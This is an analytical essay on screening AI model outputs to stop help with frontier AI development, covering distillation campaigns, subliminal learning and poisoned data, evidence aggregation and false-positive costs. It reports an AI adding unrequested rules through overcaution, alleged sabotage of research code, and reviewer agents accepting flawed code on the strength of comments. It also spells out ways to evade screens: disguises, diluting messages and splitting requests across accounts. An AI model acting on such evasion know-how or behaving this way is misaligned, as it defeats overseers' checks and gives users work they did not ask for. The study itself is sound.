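Most commercial software is distributed as machine code, which lacks nearly all of the original names, comments and structure. For decades this was a mild form of obfuscation, because rebuilding readable source code from machine code, called decompilation, took so much skilled work that few people tried it on large programs.

By October 2026 AI agents were reverse-engineering commercial games. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decomp.dev, a site where volunteers shared this work, closed because AI had broken its community. Its administrator wrote that a moderately sized game used to take several people years, and that recent models speed up the work considerably when people guide them and review the code. The administrator also complained about "half-baked, barely-functional" versions of games that people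 had rushed out with AI.

These projects had two advantages that a screen would lack. According to TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, many of them built on five or six years of work by volunteers. In most of them, the agents could also write source code, compile it, and check whether the result matched the original game byte for byte. An agent can repeat that check for hours without understanding much. A reviewer screening an AI's answer has no original to compare it with.

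*500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of rebuilding a first-person shooter with AI agents. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. They got through about 80% of the game, which started up and loaded maps. The code was "extremely readable", but the project lacked a good check and much of the code was wrong. The agents had used incorrect data types, made up some of the game's logic and left out other parts.

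The reviewing agent missed many of these errors even though it could consult the original game. It tended to accept a deviation if the coding agent had justified it in a comment. As far as anyone knows, the coding agents weren't trying to deceive the reviewer. A system with a motive to hide something could presumably mislead the reviewer at least as well, so an AI reviewer's approval of clear, well-commented code is weak evidence that the code does what the comments describe. A screen could remove the comments before the review, but the reviewer would then lose the honest ones too. Heumann's team concluded that it needed an automatic test of whether each rebuilt function matched the original.

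Benchmarks give a better idea of how well AI can read unfamiliar programs. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) introduced SRE-Bench, a set of 262 protected programs with 1,572 tasks. Experts spent more than 5,000 hours writing 19 private programs, which average about 16,900 lines, so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering public source code. The designers then applied combinations of 44 protection methods that make a program harder to analyse. In August 2026 they reported that AI agents still struggled.

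That changed within weeks. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) gives OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which fully solved 88.0% of the challenges on a single attempt and 99.2% within four. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Ordinary obfuscation is a much weaker defence against an AI reader than it was a year ago. These results don't apply to cryptographic obfuscation, whose security depends on hard mathematical problems rather than on how tedious the code is to read.

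For a screen, 88.0% is the more relevant figure. The benchmark's grader can identify the correct one of four attempts, but a reviewer with four different explanations of a program would have to choose among them. Someone hiding a function could also keep trying disguises until one falls within the remaining 12%. The readers did best with large amounts of computing, which a company could hardly use on every answer it sends out. It could save such a reader for the few answers flagged by a check that needs less computing, but then a disguise only has to get past that first check.

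## Can datasets and long projects be checked piece by piece?

A screen that reads each answer separately can judge every one correctly and still release a collection that is dangerous as a whole. A million good answers to ordinary programming questions can train another model to program, and fifty pieces of routine engineering can add up to a system for training large models. A disguised program has its hidden function in one place, where a good enough reader could find it, but these collections can be dangerous without anything hidden in any single part.

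### Distillation at scale

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, takes a great many answers, and they don't have to be about AI.

Anthropic's post *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude through more than 16 million exchanges on about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories used resellers.

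| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, use of software tools, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools in long tasks |

A single output can reveal little. For example, DeepSeek had Claude score answers against a marking scheme. A laboratory can use such scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, but a reviewer could not find anything dangerous in one answer that amounts to "7 out of 10".

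The number of exchanges per account isn't alarming either. The average was about 700, which a busy programmer could reach in a few months. (Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each of those must have sent thousands.)

The pattern of requests exposed the laboratories. Anthropic describes a typical prompt that casts Claude as an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by complete reasoning. Many honest customers write similar prompts, but variations of this one arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests at coordinated times. Anthropic identified the laboratories using IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same users. A screen that checks a single answer would miss almost all of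 this evidence.

The resellers tried to break up the pattern. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. However, Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and so could watch MiniMax adapt. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

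Fable 5's distillation classifier, which Anthropic introduced in June, uses the same visible fallback to an Opus model as the frontier-development classifier. A distiller can discard the labelled replacement answers or keep them, since Opus is also a strong teacher model. Anthropic said it had prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and would improve the classifiers' precision later.

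Nathan Lambert, the open-model researcher who objected to Fable 5's hidden safeguard, thinks distillation matters less than Anthropic suggests. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, his Interconnects reply to the February post, he calls the likely effect of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He takes the other two campaigns more seriously because, at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, they would have produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

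For comparison, Lambert says he and his colleagues used a 20-billion-token set of worked examples for Olmo 3, an open model. By his estimate of exchange length, a distiller could collect that much in 800,000 to 2 million exchanges, so a company that notices a campaign only after 13 million exchanges is too late to prevent the distiller from collecting a set that size.

Quantity is a crude measure, though. Lambert points out that a strong teacher's answers sometimes make the student worse, and researchers have to work out why case by case. Large-scale reinforcement learning also needs the student's own attempts at each problem, which no other model can supply. Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor in what the Chinese laboratories achieve in later-stage training. But he also rejects the idea that a student can never overtake its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was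 once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and he attributes much of that lead to distillation from Opus inside the company.

By June, Lambert was more critical of the evidence itself. He wrote in Interconnects that Anthropic's claims were "not transparent enough with the facts" to be fully believable. He suspects that the laboratories were tricking models into revealing their hidden reasoning, and that companies can't fully prevent this without making the models less intelligent, though he offers this only as a hypothesis.

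Anthropic can count its own traffic, so the volumes are probably about right. Outsiders can't check which laboratory was behind which account. The weakest claim is that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on what they extracted from American models. The post includes no measurement to support this claim, which also supports the export controls on chips that Anthropic favours.

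Even if Anthropic got better at detecting distillation, distillers could use other models as teachers. Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now strong enough that distillers don't need Claude or GPT. Distillers can run these models on their own machines, where nobody can screen the answers.

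### Traits that pass through numbers

Distillation data usually resembles what it teaches, so a reviewer who sees a million programming answers can at least guess that they will improve a model's programming. But *Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature* in 2026) showed that data can also teach a model something that appears nowhere in the data.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the main experiment with models that anyone can download. It has five steps:

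1. The researchers instruct a model to love, say, owls. This model is the teacher.
2. They show the teacher a short sequence of numbers and ask it to add up to ten more. They do this 30,000 times.
3. A filter removes every reply that is not a correctly formatted list of numbers, and the researchers keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on those 10,000 lists.
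5. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

A control student trains on numbers from the same model without the instruction about owls.

The effect can be large, even though both students had seen only numbers. When the teacher's favourite was Donald Trump, the control student named him in about 0.06% of its answers and the other student in about 78%.

The transfer of preferences is also erratic. Students of teachers that favored elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control students did. One of the three models, Ministral 8B, picked up almost no preferences. Chess moves also carried preferences, though more weakly than numbers. One-digit numbers transmitted more than three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected the opposite because one-digit numbers leave less room for a signal.

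Cloud and colleagues found that the effect depended on the teacher and the student sharing a base model. They explained this mathematically, and a simplified version of the argument is short. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by a small change Δ. On any set of prompts, this shifts the teacher's outputs by about JΔ, where J is a table of how strongly each weight affects each output. If training penalises the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's, one small step moves the student's weights by

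$\eta J^{T} J \Delta$

where η sets the size of the step. How far this movement goes in the direction of Δ depends on

$\Delta^{T} J^{T} J \Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2$

Because a square can't be negative, the step moves the student towards the teacher's change, whatever the prompts are about, unless that change has no effect on the outputs. The argument doesn't work for a student that starts from different weights, because its J is different.

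*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) looked for this shared change inside two open models and found that most of it amounted to a single steering vector. When the researchers erased that vector's direction from the teacher while it wrote its numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Different models represent the same concept in different directions, which would explain why the preference rarely passes from one model to another.

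Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common parameter-efficient fine-tuning method that leaves the original weights unchanged. In their tests, the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on how the conversation opened. A student model trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in up to 50% of its answers when the conversation began with the same standard instructions as in training. Without those instructions, the rate never exceeded about 13%, compared with 9% before training.

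In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found the effect in a small model even when they trained all its weights. They also found it between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and architectures. A shared base model therefore isn't necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. Among the small Pythia models, 97% of students with the same base model as their teacher ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the typical rise was 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, 19% of students beat every control, typically by less than one point. The largest rises between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

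An experiment by Tang and colleagues shows why reading the data piece by piece can't work. They recorded how often the teacher began a list with each number, then filled new lists with random draws at those frequencies, so that no number depended on the prompt or on its neighbours. Students in the Pythia model family still acquired 40 to 92% of the original preference, and those in the OLMo family acquired 5 to 36%. The only signal in these lists is that some numbers are slightly more common than they would otherwise be, and a reviewer can't see that by looking at one list.

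A reviewer with the whole dataset has a better chance. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's lists from the control lists. Given one of each, it would identify the teacher's list about 53% of the time, close to guessing. But if that small edge isn't noise and the scores are bell-shaped, the average over 10,000 lists would differ from the control average by about ten times the random error. The reviewer would need a clean set of lists from the same model for comparison, and would learn only that something had changed, not that it involved pandas.

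Abilities are more relevant to building a successor than harmless preferences for animals. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in a text. They collected 11,000 of its answers to unrelated instructions, removing any that involved counting letters or spelling. A student model trained on the rest improved from 27% to 44% accuracy at counting letters, and a variant of the method reached 60%. The control student stayed at 27%. A model from another family gained nothing from the teacher's answers, although it learned to count well when the researchers trained it on the task directly.

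The student could already count letters a little. When the skill was new to it, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, it learned only the format of the answers from the teacher's text. It made real progress only when it also learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word. Customers of a closed model generally don't get enough of that information, as Lambert points out, but anyone who runs an open model does.

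Dubiński and colleagues say their results prove that such transfer is possible, not that it matters in commercial training. For a restricted system, the shared base model is somewhat reassuring, because someone who can benefit from the hidden signal usually already has a copy of the underlying model or can train one. The signal, like other distillation, is also limited to what the teacher can do.

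A bigger worry is that a successor may inherit unwanted tendencies. In another of their experiments, a teacher model steered to cheat at chess wrote only numbers, and students trained on those numbers tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model. A company that trains new models on the outputs of its older ones is the most exposed, because the old and new models are likely to share a base. The company would learn more from a record of which model wrote the data than from reading the data.

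Harmful training data can also pass a screen without hidden signals in numbers. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that training data written by Claude could pass such a screen and still make a small model misaligned. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke and colleagues, November 2026) found that poisoned data with little effect by itself can create a hidden backdoor in a small model once someone adds clean, contrasting data.

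### Projects spread over many requests

A team that wants help with a frontier model can ask for it in pieces. It might ask one day for a program that removes duplicate documents, the next for a faster way to read files, and later for help with a job that stalls when one machine fails. Each request is ordinary engineering, but each may be slightly more common in such a project than elsewhere.

Weak evidence can become strong if there is enough of it. Let F mean that an account belongs to a forbidden project, and let $m_1$ to $m_n$ be its messages. If the messages are independent, Bayes' rule gives

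$\frac{P(F \mid m_1, \dots, m_n)}{P(\text{not } F \mid m_1, \dots, m_n)} = \frac{P(F)}{P(\text{not } F)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(m_i \mid F)}{P(m_i \mid \text{not } F)}$

The screen starts with the initial odds that a project is forbidden and multiplies them by one ratio per message. Suppose the initial odds are 1 to 10,000, and each message is 1.2 times as likely to appear in a forbidden project as in any other. One message barely changes the odds and gives no real ground for suspicion, but fifty messages multiply them by 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. The odds are then 0.91 to 1, a probability of about 48%.

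The calculation assumes that messages are independent, but real messages aren't. Someone who asks how to split a model across machines will probably ask next how to move data between those machines, whatever the model is for. The second question therefore adds little evidence, and applying its full factor of 1.2 counts much of the same evidence twice.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each message gets a suspicion score, the scores follow bell curves, and the scores of any two messages from one account have a correlation of ρ. The logarithm of the combined evidence is then the sum of the separate logarithms divided by

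$1 + (n-1)\rho$

A correlation of 0.1, which most people would call weak, is enough to ruin the result.

| Messages | Odds if independent | Odds with a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 8,300 | 1 to 8,300 |
| 10 | 1 to 1,600 | 1 to 3,800 |
| 50 | About even | 1 to 2,100 |
| 200 | 690 billion to 1 | 1 to 1,700 |

With this correlation between messages, the evidence multiplies the odds of guilt by at most 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, however many messages the account sends. A screen that wrongly treated the messages as independent would calculate a probability of guilt close to 1 after 200 messages, when the true odds were still 1,700 to 1 in favour of innocence.

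A second problem would remain even if every message were independent. The figure of 1.2 compares forbidden projects with all other accounts, most of which have nothing to do with machine learning. But a university group training a medical model and a company training a search engine also remove duplicates and deal with stalled jobs. Suppose that for every forbidden project there are 100 legitimate teams sending the same kinds of messages. The screen can distinguish these 101 accounts from those of hospitals and law firms, but it can't tell which of them is the forbidden project. If it flags every account that fits the pattern, about 99% of the flagged accounts will be innocent, and collecting more messages won't lower that share.

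The screen can improve only if it sees messages that legitimate teams rarely send. A request that mentions 5,000 servers is far more informative than fifty requests about cleaning data, but a careful team can leave the number out. Distillation is easier to detect because it requires huge numbers of similar answers, whereas a team building a training system asks different questions each time and may need only a few hundred answers.

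A determined team can also dilute the evidence by adding messages about payroll or travel. Suppose each of these is slightly less common in forbidden projects and so multiplies the odds of a forbidden project by 0.95. About 180 of them, which an AI agent could write in a few minutes, would cancel all fifty suspicious messages in the independent case.

### Message, session, account or organisation

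How much evidence a screen can add up depends on which messages it treats as belonging together.

| Unit | What the screen can catch | How a user can avoid it | What the company must keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | An answer that is dangerous by itself | Ask for the parts separately | Nothing after the check |
| Session | Parts that a user requests in one conversation | Start a new conversation for each part | The conversation until it ends |
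| Account | Projects that last for days or weeks | Use several accounts | Weeks of messages, linked to one customer |
| Organisation | Projects divided among colleagues | Use resellers or several AI companies | Messages from many people, with payment and network records to link them |

Checking single messages intrudes least on privacy, because the company can forget each one immediately. Checking a whole session intrudes only slightly more, since a chatbot has to reread the earlier conversation to answer properly anyway. But if the fifty messages from the example were independent and split evenly across ten sessions, the five messages in each session would multiply the odds by only about 2.5, so no session's odds would be higher than 1 to 4,000.

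An account is the smallest unit that can contain a long project, and checks at this level depend on how long traffic is kept. Anthropic keeps Fable traffic for 30 days, so it can check an account's activity only over that period. If the team spread its fifty messages evenly over five months, the record would never contain more than about ten, leaving the odds at 1 to 1,600 even if the messages were independent. A six-month record would cover the whole project, but it would also contain six months of every other customer's unpublished research, legal drafts and source code, which a thief or a court order could expose.

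A company could intrude less on customers' privacy by keeping a running suspicion score for each account and deleting the text. The score takes up a few bytes and can cover years of activity. However, nobody could then check whether the company had counted the same evidence twice, and a customer contesting a block would have only a number to point to.

Linking accounts to an organisation is the most intrusive option. Anthropic traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The same methods would work on a journalist or a small company that wanted to stay anonymous. They also don't cover projects split between AI companies. If the team sent half its messages to Claude and half to a competitor's model, each company would see 25 of the 50 and calculate odds of about 1 to 100. Anthropic already shares technical indicators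 of distillation with other laboratories, cloud providers and authorities. Combining evidence about ordinary engineering would mean sharing far more about customers who had probably done nothing wrong.

The unit can also be too large. A company that sells a coding assistant built on Claude may send questions from a hundred thousand unrelated programmers through one account. A few hundred of them will ask about training models each week, and together their questions could look like one large project. A screen that adds up evidence by organisation would need to know which end user sent each message, and the company may have promised its users not to share that information.

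None of these units is suited to detecting insertion, in which a system slips parts of a design into its answers to many customers. Each customer's record contains only an innocent question and one odd fragment in the answer. The parts are linked only by the system that produced them, so a reviewer would have to compare its answers across all customers and look for code that the requests don't explain. That requires keeping everyone's answers, including those of customers nobody suspects.

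## How much legitimate work does a screen block, and who bears the cost?

Nearly everyone who sends a request to a public AI model has an ordinary reason, so a screen can be right almost every time and still block more legitimate requests than dangerous ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a company receives 10 million requests, of which 3,000 are dangerous, and its screen catches 90% of the dangerous ones. The screen blocks 2,700 dangerous requests and misses 300, and how many legitimate requests it blocks depends on its false positive rate.

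| False positive rate | Legitimate requests blocked | Precision with 3,000 dangerous requests | Precision with only 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100,000 | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 0.1% | About 10,000 | 21% | 2.6% |
| 0.01% | About 1,000 | 73% | 21% |

If p is the share of requests that are dangerous, r is recall and f is the false positive rate, then

$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}$

If there are 3,000 dangerous requests, f, the share of harmless requests that the screen blocks, has to be below about 0.027% for most blocked requests to be dangerous. If there are 300, f has to be below about 0.0027%. The company can't easily find out how many dangerous requests there are. It can read a sample of blocked requests and count the harmless ones, but it also has to find the dangerous requests that got through. In the 3,000 case, the screen misses 300, and a random sample of 10,000 released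 requests would contain, on average, 0.3 of them.

The mistakes also fall on relatively few people. Suppose 1% of the requests, or 100,000, are about training AI models, and all 10,000 mistakes at the 0.1% rate fall among them. Machine-learning engineers then lose one request in ten, and other users lose none. If the mistakes are independent, an engineer who sends 20 requests in an afternoon has an 88% chance of at least one block. They probably aren't independent, because a team whose code happens to resemble a frontier project would be blocked repeatedly, while other teams might never be blocked.

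One mistaken flag can also affect several answers. When a company uses the automatic fallback in Anthropic's API, Anthropic sends later requests in a flagged conversation straight to the fallback model for about an hour.

### Biology as a comparison

Biology is the nearest subject with published measurements. Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In testing, the company had found that the model could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't get elsewhere. A more precise classifier wasn't ready, and waiting for one would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

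*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside test from June, put 120 multiple-choice questions to Fable 5. The questions came from MMLU, a standard set of exam-style questions, with 15 from each of eight subjects. Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
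| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy, econometrics | 0 in each |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. With so few questions, the gap between school biology and virology could be due to chance, but the classifier didn't block school biology less often.

The overall block rate of 36% (43 of 120) is a poor guide to ordinary use, because five of the eight subjects were in or near the areas that Anthropic meant to protect. The other three subjects had no blocks in 45 questions, but that result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to about 6%. To show that the rate was below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 harmless questions in a row without a block. The test also left out MMLU's machine-learning section.

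In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology-related fallbacks then fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Users can now usually get Fable's help with lab results, symptoms and coursework, but professional biologists' dual-use questions still go to Opus 5.

The 85% figure implies that at least 85 of every 100 biology blocks at launch were mistakes by Anthropic's own standard, if the new version still stops everything it should, as the company says it generally does. The original classifier's precision was therefore at most 15%, even if every dual-use question counts as dangerous. Users put up with this for about two months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) describes it as a running joke, but some users also had sessions stop in the middle of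 a task.

A similar rewrite would probably achieve less in machine learning. Most of the blocked biology questions had nothing to do with laboratory work, so the designers could list harmless uses, such as explaining a blood test, and train the classifier to allow them. Requests that look like frontier AI development come mostly from engineers with real training code, and the code may be the same whether the project is harmless or worrying. Professional biology has the same problem. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and it continued to block the professionals. Frontier development resembles virology much more than school biology, so the August improvement is a poor guide to how much better tuning could help there.

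The case for a wide safety margin is also weaker for machine learning than for biology. Anthropic accepted many false positives in biology because a single misuse could be catastrophic, whereas help with a training run usually adds up over weeks. The company blocks machine learning far less broadly than it blocked biology, but it warns in its guide for programmers that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the frontier-development classifier.

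### Safety research and outside tests

Some of the researchers who complained in June work on AI safety. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the border between frontier development and other AI research is extremely blurry, if it exists at all. For example, some safety researchers change a model's pretraining so that it learns fewer harmful tendencies, which requires a pretraining pipeline. Others have to run large models across many chips to study how the models work internally.

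The post's author talked to many friends in safety research during the first day. Almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, and they were very hesitant to use Fable. Their hesitation came from secrecy more than from blocking, and Anthropic's traffic figures would not show it.

After Anthropic made the intervention visible, a commenter under the post described being moved to Opus 4.8 while checking some doubtful mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. This looks like a false positive, because checking a paper's mathematics is very different from building a distributed training system. But the commenter thought the replacement's work was good and wouldn't have noticed the switch without the notice. One anecdote can't establish a rate, but it suggests that a mistaken block does fairly little harm when the fallback model is nearly as good, though the screen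 also achieves least in that case.

Goldman reports that Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, complained that people using AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease would lose help with the AI part of their work. The published examples of frontier development wouldn't normally cover a small model that reads tumour scans. The complaint is stronger for a team that trains a very large model to design drugs, because its project could trigger both the biology classifier and the frontier-development classifier.

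While the safeguard was hidden, outside evaluators couldn't tell whether the model had failed a task or the safeguard had intervened. Visible blocks let them tell the difference, but they then faced awkward choices about how to score blocked tasks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, describes how several evaluators handled this.

Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 in two ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable scored 93.2% and ranked second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable refused. It scored 55.6% and ranked 94th when Vals counted refusals as failures. Neither figure measures Fable's knowledge of science, because the first includes Opus's answers and the second depends mostly on how many questions the classifier blocked.

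Safeguards interrupted long tasks more often than the average task. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, while Agents' Last Exam, a test of long projects, reported refusals on about 35%. The two tests cover different subjects, but a long project also gives a classifier many more chances to fire. The pass rate was 22.8% on the long tasks that Fable handled alone and 17.6% on those that the safeguards diverted to Opus. Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so the evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they were scoring.

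The ARC Prize Foundation didn't run its verified tests, because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have given the company a copy of the secret questions. Retaining traffic to check for attacks spread over several weeks and keeping a test secret are both reasonable aims, but they conflict in this case.

Most of these blocks concerned biology and cybersecurity. For frontier development, a good test of AI research ability would include tasks such as building training infrastructure, which the classifier targets. Outsiders who want to know whether Fable is good enough at this work to need a screen therefore have to test it with the screen in place, and the screen can block part of the test.

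Nathan Lambert makes the broadest case for exempting outside researchers. In his Interconnects essay, he accepts that the safeguard would affect few users, but argues that they include the people who study AI and spread understanding of it beyond a handful of companies. He considers this work crucial to keeping AI safe. He also thinks no private company will keep sole control of such a powerful technology. In the long run, he expects that either governments will control it or it will be open, and he prefers openness.

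The first part of Lambert's argument is persuasive, since outside researchers find faults that the companies miss or would rather not discuss. The second part is more of a forecast, and it partly weakens his case. If open models spread everything that AI can contribute to building AI, they also spread it to developers with no safeguards. But Lambert asked why Anthropic hadn't used an ordinary visible classifier for AI research, rather than demanding unrestricted access. He praised the company when it switched to one, but said the change didn't fully repair the broken trust.

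### The accusations of November 2026

That lost trust made a later accusation much easier to believe. On 24 November 2026, Pietro Schirano, the head of the software company MagicPath and a former Anthropic employee, posted that if people use Claude for AI research, the models will "try to sabotage the work at every stage". He had built an add-on called DoNotSabotage that sends AI research to OpenAI's or Google's models instead. The post drew 2.5 million views, according to *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research* (Faisal, 2026).

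Other developers soon added their own cases. *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes two of them. A developer known as Astropulse, who makes AI models for pixel art, found that a model built with Claude's help looked worse after 24,000 training steps than one built with Google's Gemini Neon after 4,000. A review of the code found that Claude had frozen the text conditioning despite explicit instructions not to. It had also recomputed the same text data at every step instead of storing it, and repeated one operation four to six times per step.

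In the second case, Jake Kozloski, founder of the matchmaking company Keeper, claimed that Claude had secretly added rules to a model of attraction so that the model ignored users' stated skin-colour preferences. He also accused Claude of deliberately damaging a model that estimates IQ.

In a third complaint, Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, said that the behaviour had interrupted his research in set theory, but he later explained that he was criticising Anthropic's measures against distillation instead.

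Edwin Arbus, of Anthropic's communications team, denied the accusation, writing that "Claude has not been trained to sabotage work" (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Denies Claims That Claude is Trained To Sabotage Work*, 2026). He added that Claude makes mistakes and that other AI agents may find them. According to Cornelißen's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026), he also said that screenshots of an outdated Fable 5 system card had fuelled the alarm. The hidden safeguard described in the card was real, but Anthropic had withdrawn it in June.

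Arbus blamed many of the reports on "overcaution", in which Claude becomes too attached to rules it made up during a long task. He said this also happened outside machine learning and in Anthropic's own work. He advised users to have Claude list its self-made rules and delete the unnecessary ones. Even if overcaution explains the Keeper case, the fault is serious, because the customer received a program with an extra rule that nobody had requested. A screen for deliberate insertions would have to distinguish them from well-meant additions like this, which may be far more common.

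Some of the evidence against Claude was its own confession. Schirano said that when he confronted the model, it admitted to a mistake but didn't explain it. Drew Breunig, the founder of Cmpnd, replied that such interrogations prove nothing, because a model questioned after a long and disappointing session will almost always apologise, even for a good choice. His logic is right, and a denial from Claude would be equally weak evidence. If, hypothetically, a model that had sabotaged the code would confess 95% of the time and one that had made an honest error would confess 90% of the time, a confession would multiply the odds of sabotage by only 1.06. A confession is strong evidence only if models that did not sabotage the code rarely confess.

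The two pixel-art models aren't strong evidence either. They came from different pieces of code, and the claim that Claude had made "active decisions" to slow down the developer's other projects came from an audit by Gemini, a competing model. Freezing the wrong part of a model and failing to store a result are also ordinary programming errors. Hacker News users reported that Claude and OpenAI's Codex made equally clumsy choices once a project went beyond well-documented topics.

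A better test keeps the task the same and changes only what the model is told about it. Xinya Du, a professor at the University of Texas at Dallas, tried this by telling Claude Code that its code would train a new model and that no human would review it. At first he reported that Claude took 42% longer and produced 25% fewer kernels that beat PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Another researcher then pointed out that Du had overlooked a time limit of 1,200 seconds, so slow work that ran out of time could have been mistaken for bad work.

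Du repeated the comparison on 36 tasks, and the gap in quality shrank to 7% and was not statistically significant. Claude also wrote about a quarter more code and ran more commands when it believed nobody would check, so it doesn't seem to have been slacking.

The corrected result removes the best evidence for sabotage, but it doesn't prove that there was none. If each task gave one success or failure under each instruction, chance could produce a gap of around 20 percentage points, and a modest real effect could easily go unnoticed. Du's message also changed both the purpose of the code and whether there was a reviewer. As of 28 November, Cornelißen had found no independent investigation of the accusations. Deliberate sabotage is therefore unproven, and honest error or overcaution explains the published cases at least as well.

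The episode did draw attention to a limit that Anthropic had disclosed. In training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, the company held back progress in the research skills that could most directly speed up AI development. Both models perform at about the level of Opus 5.5 in areas such as optimising kernels and improving the architecture of language models. Anthropic says that the limit does not affect ordinary machine-learning research, agentic programming or interpretability research, and that nothing changes while the model is answering.

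A limit built into the model can't be triggered by mistake, and users can't get round it by rewording a request. But it produces no notice, so an engineer who gets a mediocre kernel from Fable 5.2 can't tell whether she has reached the limit, met an ordinary error or asked for something impossible. Cornelißen points out that Anthropic can't rule out effects on work that users consider ordinary. Du's comparison couldn't have detected such a limit, because the limit would lower the scores under both instructions. Disclosing the limit publicly is much more honest than hiding it, as happened with the June safeguard, but it leaves the individual user with much the same doubt.

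### Who decides?

The complaints about accuracy reflect an underlying dispute over Anthropic's authority to decide which customers may have help with frontier AI, since it builds frontier AI itself. Futurism quotes Will Brown, research lead at the startup Prime Intellect, as saying it felt as if the company were telling the public "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research".

Jeremy Howard, whose posts Willison (2026) reproduces, proposed the opposite rule. The laboratory with the best model would agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else would have access to it. Howard argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stand still, and no single company would pull ahead. He added that he doesn't want to slow AI down himself, and was describing what a company should do if it says it wants to.

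Howard's proposal is a good test of sincerity, but it would not "by definition" stop the frontier from moving. If every rival can use the best model to build its next one, some rival will probably produce a better model. The rule would spread power more evenly, but the race would continue. His description of the present arrangement is more accurate. The AI-assisted acceleration that METR found was at Anthropic, which is free to use its own models to build their successors.

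The training limit answers a small part of the objection, because it also applies to Mythos 5.2, which only vetted partners can use. But it would not stop Anthropic from using an unreleased model without the limit.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, defends the screen. Without the safeguards, he argues, the public would have had neither Fable nor an unrestricted Mythos, and would have used Opus for everything rather than only in the roughly 5% of cases where a classifier fires.

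This reply is strong for biology and cybersecurity, where Anthropic had already kept an earlier Mythos model from the public because of its hacking skills. It is much weaker for frontier development, because Anthropic soon released Opus 5 with comparable research skills and no such classifier. It is hard to believe the company would have withheld Fable 5 altogether over a risk it then accepted in Opus 5.

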